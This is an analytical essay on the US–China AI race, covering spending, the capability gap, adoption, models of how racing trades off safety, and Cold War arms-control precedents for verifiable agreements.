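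AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and DeepSeek's release drew different reactions from Sputnik, and neither was a military threat, since AlphaGo came from a company and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Two days after Lee's last game, South Korea announced an AI research programme worth about $860 million. A convincing demonstration was enough to prompt this, even though South Korea was an ally of both Britain and the United States and faced no threat from them. In 2025 investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought DeepSeek's methods would reduce demand for chips, whereas a race like the one that followed Sputnik in 1957 would have increased it.

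### National plans

| Plan | Date | What it funded or changed |
|---|---|---|
| China's New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | Aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030; no single budget, but ministries and local governments set up their own programmes |
| China's AI Plus | August 2025 | Set targets for use: 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |
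| China's current five-year plan | 2026–2030 | Extends AI Plus across the economy; the Communist Party's proposals also promised "extraordinary measures" for chips and other core technologies |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Listed more than 90 actions, such as faster permits, fewer rules and support for exports; no new money from Congress |
| US Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Connects government laboratories' computers and data for AI research; no defined budget at first |

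Before China published its 2017 plan, the government had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and its officials had studied the research plan that the Obama administration published that October. The 2017 plan came out two months after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, so the match may have affected the timing.

The 2017 plan's clearest effect was on education. In 2019 the education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities, and by 2022 about 440 offered them. The government also chose companies to lead particular fields, such as Baidu for driverless cars and Tencent for medical imaging. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's strongest developers today, were founded in 2023, after the government had made these choices.

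In the United States, warnings about China have led to many documents but much less research funding. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress, which saw China as the main competitor, recommended raising federal spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. In 2025 the government spent about a tenth of that.

### Spending compared with the Moon race

NASA's budget of $5.9 billion in 1966 was about 0.73 percent of GDP. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. The government would have to spend about $225 billion a year on AI to match NASA's peak share.

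Defence spending adds to this, but the amount depends on what counts as AI. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, much of it for drones and other vehicles. Even if all of that money counts as AI spending, it is only about 0.05 percent of US GDP.

Private investment in AI is far larger in the United States than in China. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index, puts it at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. These figures cover money that investors put into AI companies, but not the roughly $400 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on their own data centres and equipment that year.

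China's public spending is harder to measure. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, or at most 0.06 percent of GDP. Most state support goes to companies and data centres rather than research. Government venture funds invested about $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. In mid-2025 Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, about 400 billion of it from the government.

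| Spending | Amount | Share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | 0.73% |
| US federal AI research outside defence, 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.01% |
| The same, plus the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems | $16.7 billion | 0.05% |
| Private investment in US AI companies, 2025 | $286 billion | 0.9% |
| Capital spending by four large US technology companies, 2025 | about $400 billion | 1.3% |
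| Private investment in Chinese AI companies, 2025 | $12 billion | 0.06% |
| Chinese capital spending on AI, 2025 forecast | $84–98 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| Government part of that forecast | $56 billion | 0.3% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. AI start-ups, for example, spend much of their investors' money renting the large companies' data centres. Those companies also build abroad and for purposes other than AI. But these problems are too small to change the contrast with the Moon race. Even if rivalry with China accounted for all federal AI research spending and all the money the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems, the total would be only about 4 percent of what the four companies spent.

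In China the government may pay for more than half of AI capital spending, so rivalry could explain a larger part of the surge there. But rivalry can't explain all of the public money. The Chinese government also invested heavily in high-speed rail and solar panels, where it had no comparable contest with the United States.

### When spending rose

If rivalry drives spending, a country's spending should rise after its rival does something impressive or threatening. Stanford's figures for private investment provide a rough test of this.

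| Year | Private AI investment, United States | Private AI investment, China | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $47 billion | $13 billion | US chip rules (October) and ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | $67 billion | $8 billion | First full year after both |
| 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | Rapid growth in sales of AI services |
| 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (January) |

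American investment in AI began to climb after ChatGPT, an American product, showed how many people wanted to use AI. In China, private investment fell by about 40 percent in the year after ChatGPT and the American chip rules, even though both were very clear challenges from a rival. A weak economy and the government's earlier crackdown on internet companies probably influenced Chinese investors more than the rivalry did.

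American AI investment jumped in 2025 after DeepSeek's success, but companies had made many of their plans before it. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion building programme the day after DeepSeek released R1, too soon to be a response. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, to about $13 billion, which gave investors a good commercial reason to put in more money.

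The timing of government decisions is also weak evidence for a Sputnik effect. On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered officials to write the AI Action Plan, four days before the fall in share prices that made DeepSeek famous. China registered a state AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan three days before DeepSeek released R1. In February, the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. The company was responding to new demand at home after a Chinese success.

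Rivalry might have raised spending steadily, without causing a jump after any single event, because officials and investors in both countries had expected a technological contest for years. Dates alone can't rule this out. A steady effect is more plausible for Chinese state funds than for American companies, which have to justify their spending to shareholders.

### Rivalry between companies

American companies have made every frontier AI model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. The closest competitor to OpenAI or Google has therefore usually been another American company. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. In 2022, ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers so much that they declared a "code red" and moved staff onto competing products.

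Chinese companies also compete fiercely with each other. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Alibaba cut one of its own by 97 percent within weeks. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories, each strong enough to affect prices. Such competition would be surprising in a centrally run race, and is much more like that between chip makers in the 1960s than like the Soviet Moon programme.

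Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest sources of AI innovation and contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space and the internet, where public money was decisive. The contrast holds for current spending, but these companies also built on decades of publicly funded research.

Rivalry between states may have had more effect on what governments allow. American companies regularly cite China when they ask for faster permits or lighter rules. Without that argument, Congress might have taxed or restricted them more, and the surge would have been smaller, though nobody has estimated by how much.

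### Energy, permits and contracts

Governments can also speed up AI without funding research. On the day Trump published the AI Action Plan, he ordered faster federal permits for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of power. A two-year delay in connecting power can leave billions of dollars of chips idle, so a quicker permit may be worth more to a company than a research grant.

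Tax law helps too. Since January 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once, instead of over about six years. A $100 server saves them $21 in tax either way at the current rate, but getting all of it immediately is worth about $2.30 more, assuming an interest rate of 7 percent. If companies bought $300 billion of equipment for American data centres in a year, they would gain about $7 billion, or twice the federal budget for civilian AI research. But the deduction also covers tractors and printing presses, so it is hard to attribute it to rivalry with China.

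Military contracts are more clearly a product of rivalry, but they are small relative to the companies' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would have been about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue for one year. In 1962, by contrast, chip makers had almost no customers except the government.

American AI companies depend little on Pentagon contracts. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, but Anthropic continued to make some of the world's most capable models.

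China's indirect help is more closely connected to the rivalry. Some provinces have offered electricity discounts of up to half to data centres that use Chinese chips, which offsets the chips' higher power use. The state has also supported large clusters of Chinese hardware. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the country's first homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI processors is now in use. China would have had much less reason to build it from Chinese parts without American chip controls.

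### The gap in model capability

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American ones. The main estimates are fairly consistent when they measure the gap in time.

| Test | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
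| UK AISI, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI had found a slightly longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and its estimate fell in 2026. The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps.

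Other sources describe the gap as almost gone. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15 percent early in the year to about 3 percent in the autumn.

Many tests are now too easy to separate the best models, so a gap of 3 percent and a gap of six months can both be accurate. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models are a good example.

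| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

The programming test is also private, so developers cannot train their models on its questions. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI, using its own private test, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but Epoch AI and the British institute have found similar lags.

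Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two American models did so in six and seven.

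Chinese experts disagree about how far China still trails the United States in AI. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since shrunk to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a government research academy, was less optimistic, pointing to weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use. He also said that Chinese chips often run on different software, so developers lose time adapting their models. The Soviet computer industry had a similar problem with incompatible machines, though Chinese companies have far more freedom to settle on a standard.

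### Who uses AI more?

Estimates of AI use differ so much that it isn't clear which country is ahead. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States 21st and leaves China out of the top 25. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own software, with adjustments for other devices. The official China Internet Network Information Center reports much higher use in China.

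| Measure | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Microsoft | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% (first quarter) |
| China, Microsoft | 15.4% | Outside the top 25 | Outside the top 25 |
| China, official count | 36.5% | 42.8% | Over 50% (June) |

The mid-2025 Microsoft figures come from THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and the official figure for the end of 2025 comes from Huanqiu. Microsoft's figure for China may be too low because it starts with data from Windows computers, while many Chinese people use AI only on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data cover parts of China poorly. The official Chinese figure may be too high if it includes people who have tried a chatbot only a few times.

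The two sources also calculate their percentages from different populations, Microsoft from people aged 15 to 64 and the Chinese source from everyone. China had 515 million users in mid-2025, which would be about 54 percent of its working-age population if all of them were of working age. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025. Judging by surveys, the two countries may have been nearly level.

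### What diffusion theory predicts

Ding's theory is that a country's rise depends on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology, which implies that a six-month lead in the best model matters less than it might appear to. The United States and China seem to be making different bets on whether wide use matters more than having the best model. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as privately funded and concentrated on the frontier, and the Chinese strategy as increasingly centred on deployment at scale.

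In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding argues that the United States worries too much about its inventions leaking abroad and should do more to spread AI through its own economy. He also thinks China will adopt AI less effectively the more the Communist Party directs the process. Central planning can build high-speed railways, but small and medium-sized businesses have to find out for themselves where AI is useful.

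China's user numbers offer some support for his view of planning. The number of generative AI users rose by 266 million in the first half of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). This increase came after DeepSeek released a good free model and before the government announced AI Plus. In each of the next two half-years, with AI Plus in place, the number rose by roughly 90 to 100 million. The largest increase therefore did not depend on the plan, though the later slowdown does not prove that the plan failed, because growth would have slowed anyway as fewer people were left to convert.

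But Ding's theory concerns the efficiency of whole industries, which personal use measures poorly. About 76 percent of Chinese users ask AI to answer questions, which may be convenient without making their employers more productive. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking at 70.1 percent, yet it is not expected to become the leading economic power. There are still no comparable figures for how deeply American and Chinese firms have changed their work.

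Ding has argued elsewhere that China was much better at inventing new technology than at spreading it. In international indicators from around 2020, China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and 47th for diffusion. Those figures predate ChatGPT, and China now has some clear strengths in application. According to CIW, it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and it could put AI into them quickly. But robots are concentrated in manufacturing, and Japan, which also had excellent factories in the 1980s, gained less from computers than the United States did.

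Open models complicate the contest further because American firms can use Chinese models and Chinese firms can learn from American ones. In the 30 days to early October 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Inventions that spread this easily give the inventor's country less of an advantage, as happened with British machinery after smugglers took it to France.

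### Could a short lead grow?

All of this assumes that AI resembles electricity or steam. A serious objection is that AI can do much more than a steam engine could to help engineers design its successor. It can write software, run experiments and suggest new methods, so a better model could help its owner build the next one sooner. A lead of a few months might then grow until rivals could no longer catch up. Segal thinks self-improving systems could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everybody else. He also notes that many leaders of AI companies expect superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field, within three to five years, though other researchers doubt this.

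A simple model helps to show when a lead would grow. Let *A* be a country's AI capability, and let *f*(*A*) be the speed of research that this capability allows. The leader improves at the speed *f*(*A*). The follower has fewer chips, so when it reaches the same capability it improves at only *c* times that speed:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,f(A)$$

The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If it starts at *L*₀, then after *t* years it is

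$$L_t=L_0+(1-c)\,t$$

The function *f* cancels out, so the lag in time depends only on the follower's relative pace, however strongly AI speeds up AI research. This is because the follower gets the same boost when it reaches the same capability. But the same lag means a much larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In the next table, the lag starts at six months, and the leader's speed doubles every year in the cases with feedback.

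| Case | Lag after three years | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the leader's original speed |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, equal pace | 6 months | 6 |
| Feedback, equal pace | 6 months | 41 |
| No feedback, follower at 80% of the pace | 13 months | 13 |
| Feedback, follower at 80% of the pace | 13 months | 74 |

A country could stay six months behind and still face a far more capable opponent. The difference in capability would matter most for uses that take effect quickly, such as cyberattacks, and less for anything that needs new factories or trained workers. Diffusion theory would remain a good guide to economic growth as long as firms need years to reorganise their work, but it would be less reliable if AI systems learned to do the reorganising.

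So far, Chinese developers' lag behind American ones has not grown. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal. If research speed depended only on computing power, *c* would be 0.2 and the lag would have grown by nearly ten months a year. Instead, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 and was four to eight months in the 2026 tests. Chinese companies must have made up the difference in other ways, including efficient methods, published research, rented chips and distillation from American models. It is also easier to reproduce an advance once another developer has shown that it is possible.

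The gap in capability has not clearly narrowed, however. On Epoch AI's index, the best American model was nearly 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed American ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. Open-weight and Chinese models are not identical groups, but most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Faster progress at the frontier would explain a shorter lag with about the same gap in points.

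AI also appears to be speeding up programming, which is a large part of AI research. Microsoft found that AI agents contributed to 2.3 million accepted changes on the software site GitHub in March 2026, 28 times as many as ten months earlier. But more code does not necessarily mean faster discoveries, and the number of American software developers was still growing. Research also needs experiments, which take computing power and time even if AI writes the programs for them. Chinese developers can also use AI to write code, so this progress helps both countries.

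The American advantage could grow if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and can no longer distil American models, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* suggests might happen. American companies could also extend their lead by keeping their best models for their own research, since a rival cannot distil a model it cannot access. That would cost them sales in the short run, and competition with each other makes it hard for any of them to delay a release.

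Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind American models. If the lag grew from six months to nine over a year, Chinese developers would be advancing at about three-quarters of the American pace. At that rate, they would be a year behind after two years. A one-year lag was normal in 2023, but it could mean a much larger difference in capability by 2028.

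## How racing affects safety and the chance of agreement

A country that is six months ahead in AI could spend those months testing its systems before using them, but it may not dare to if a rival would use the time to catch up. The best-known model of this choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where the competitors are "teams" that can be companies or states.

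### Trading safety for speed

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

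Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. At best, it then owns an AI that works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays if

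$$s-d>s(1-e)$$

or, after rearranging, if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford without losing the race is

$$s_{\text{max}}=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{e}\right)$$

This matches the result in the paper. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows safety of 0.5. At full enmity, that level of safety would require a lead of 0.5. Better relations can therefore improve safety as much as a longer lead.

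If complete safety takes a year longer than no precautions at all, a six-month lead, roughly what the United States has over China, is a *d* of 0.5 and allows safety of 0.5 at full enmity. But if another American company is only one month behind the leading one, the leader's one-month lead allows safety of only 0.08 at full enmity, or 0.2 at an enmity of 0.4. A national lead improves safety only if something, such as regulation, stops companies at home from cutting safety to beat each other.

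### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also examine what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes its AI more likely to fail in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

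$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

again with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a μ of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

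Adding teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

In the cases of the German atomic bomb and the missile gap, Americans raced because they didn't know how far ahead they were, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safer. The size of the lead explains most of the contradiction. A leader who knows that its lead is at least *e* can choose complete safety, and the Americans may have had a lead that large without knowing it. Such leads are uncommon in the model: with two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, the lead is too small for complete safety three-quarters of the time. The model's ignorant teams also have realistic expectations about their rivals, unlike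 American leaders in 1942 and 1958.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model races in which the weaker team sometimes wins, and vary how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. News about capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous. Teams that learn they are level compete harder and take more risks, while teams that learn they are far apart can relax. So a government that publishes the results of its AI tests might calm a one-sided race or intensify a close one.

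*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which states race however large the potential catastrophe. The reason is easiest to see when both sides' systems are equally dangerous. A state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the same probability of disaster whether or not it waits, so its decision depends on the advantage of being first, not the size of the disaster. The result is less bleak if waiting can persuade the rival to wait too, or if the state's own system would be safer.

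Sharing the winnings is another way to make a race safer, because a team that will get part of the prize has less reason to fear losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting AI companies promise to give away much of any extremely large profit. In the extended model, companies often gain by making this promise, especially when the race is dangerous. Sharing would be harder for states, because nobody can force a superpower to keep such a promise the way a court can force a company.

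All these models assume that safety work slows development. Sometimes it speeds development up, because customers and generals don't want a system they can't rely on. But companies do appear to face the trade-off. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous AI models. It now says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

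In some cases during the Cold War, haste clearly killed people. In October 1960 Soviet technicians tried to repair a new missile on its launch pad without draining the fuel, because their commanders wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution. The missile exploded and killed dozens of people, including the head of the missile forces. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft, after three uncrewed tests had all gone badly. Accidents also happen without a race, as the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 showed, so a list of disasters doesn't show how much danger the rivalry added.

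### Racing to keep a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming military power, and thinks it would be disastrous for an authoritarian government to get it first. He also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous stage, while a country only two months ahead could not. He predicts that the American government will eventually take over the development of superintelligence, much as it did with the atomic bomb.

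In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave little evidence that China had such a programme. A year later, Trump's Genesis order also invoked the Manhattan Project but did not set up a state project to build AGI.

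A real AI Manhattan Project would be harder to hide and protect than the original. The United States built its bomb in secret, and neither Germany nor Japan could have attacked the factories if they had known about them. Today satellites can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and China has missiles and skilled hackers that could attack it. A central project could, however, merge the leading American companies, which would stop them from racing each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger usually makes a race safer. But the government might not use its lead to improve safety.

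*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing serves a state's own interests. A state that races has to avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow down other countries' developers. Both make agreement harder, and the lack of rules leaves less time for safety research. The paper also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers, who might still have nuclear weapons. If it could not, winning is worth less than Aschenbrenner believes, while the danger of an accident is the same.

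Aschenbrenner's best answer is that unilateral restraint does not remove the danger if China continues. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a deal that both sides can check. His argument about the lead is also incomplete, because it shows only that a leader could slow down. The leader would still have to recognise the dangerous stage and then give up part of a hard-won advantage. The Manhattan Project had a huge lead over Germany by 1944, and it did not slow down when its leaders learned this.

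### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could provide a different kind of stability. They think no major power would let a rival build an AI that could defeat it. The threatened power would start by spying on the rival and covertly sabotaging its software. If that failed, it could attack power stations and finally bomb the computers. Since each side knows this, neither should try to race ahead. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). They oppose an AI Manhattan Project because it would be easy to see and would invite such attacks.

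Two past attacks on nuclear programmes support part of the argument. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. But the targets were much weaker than the attackers, and neither attack ended the threat. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme.

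Attacks on stronger countries have been rarer. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese nuclear programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev was not interested, and in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites but backed down. American and Soviet leaders accepted a nuclear-armed China even though they had a strong motive to attack, a huge military advantage and a poorly defended target.

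Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat than a few Chinese bombs, and that a cyberattack is far less risky than an air raid. That makes small-scale sabotage quite likely, but it doesn't show that sabotage would probably stop a determined great power, especially if the decisive progress came from a better method that runs on ordinary computers. The stand-off would also depend on each side's guesses about how close the other was to superintelligence, and such guesses can be badly wrong, as they were in the missile gap.

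### A race that defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence is powerful enough to decide a conflict between states, a rival may start a war to prevent it. The same power could make losing control of it catastrophic. Even if its makers keep control, whoever runs the project could use it against democracy at home, which the race was supposed to protect.

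They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would rather cheat whatever the other does. Which of the two a state faces depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose it values sole possession of superintelligence at 1, a joint pause at 0.7 and a disaster at 0. If it were certain to win by cheating on the pause, cheating would be worth 1 minus the chance of disaster.

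| Chance of disaster, as the state sees it | Value of cheating | Value of the pause | Choice if the rival keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.7 | Cheat |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.7 | Cheat |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.7 | Keep the pause |

Above 30 percent, a selfish government would keep the agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

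Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a race would be a bad bet on their own assumptions, but leaders may not believe the risk is as high as they assume. Experts disagree enormously about it, and a politician who wants to race can easily find one who says 5 percent. Even a government that puts the risk at 40 percent can't be sure that its rival does, and it may start racing because it expects the rival to cheat. For restraint, governments would also need similar beliefs about the danger and some way to detect cheating.

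### A race that talk could create

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, doubts that the race existed as Americans describe it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but finds little evidence that China's government was racing for a superintelligence that would let it dominate the world. Chinese policy put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. American companies had an interest in talking about a race because it helped them resist regulation and win public support. If the United States acts as if the story were true, by cutting safety rules and blocking Chinese access to chips, China may decide that it has to race.

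The mistaken belief in a missile gap helped cause a real arms build-up, which is a precedent for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. China's AI Plus plan also supports the argument, because it has no target for superintelligence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can point out that DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main objective in February 2025. They can also argue that the Chinese government could change course quickly and secretly, because it owns part of the country's computing power and can give orders to its companies. These points show that China could join a race for superintelligence, which Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny, but not that the Chinese state had already entered one.

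By late 2026 the difference was becoming harder to see. President Trump now calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. China's effort to replace American chips also looks like what Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about, although it began before the chip controls.

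### What Cold War rivals could agree on

The United States and the Soviet Union signed important agreements even though they distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. The terms they could agree on depended heavily on what each side could verify.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign. The treaty needed no inspectors, because aircraft could collect radioactive dust and instruments could detect the sound and shock of an explosion from far away. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Kennedy's negotiators wanted seven visits a year. Khrushchev offered two or three, then withdrew the offer, so the treaty did not cover underground tests. Fallout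 dropped sharply, but testing continued underground, where the United States eventually carried out about four-fifths of all its tests.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide their launchers from them. But neither could tell from satellite images how many warheads a missile carried. The agreements did not limit warheads, partly for this reason and partly because the United States wanted to keep its lead in putting several on one missile. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The limit on defences worked better because it suited both sides. A missile shield is expensive, and the other side can overwhelm it by building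 more missiles.

The ban on biological weapons, also from 1972, had no inspections. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, mainly because his advisers saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then greatly expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Inspections might not have prevented this, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

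Sharing safety technology for nuclear warheads needed much less trust. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with electronic locks that open only with the right code. American officials told the Soviets about the general idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. After 1991 the United States gave Russia armoured blankets and better rail cars for moving warheads, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. The Americans did not have to check that Russia was using good locks, because Russia had strong reasons of its own to use them. The main difficulty was helping without revealing how the weapons worked.

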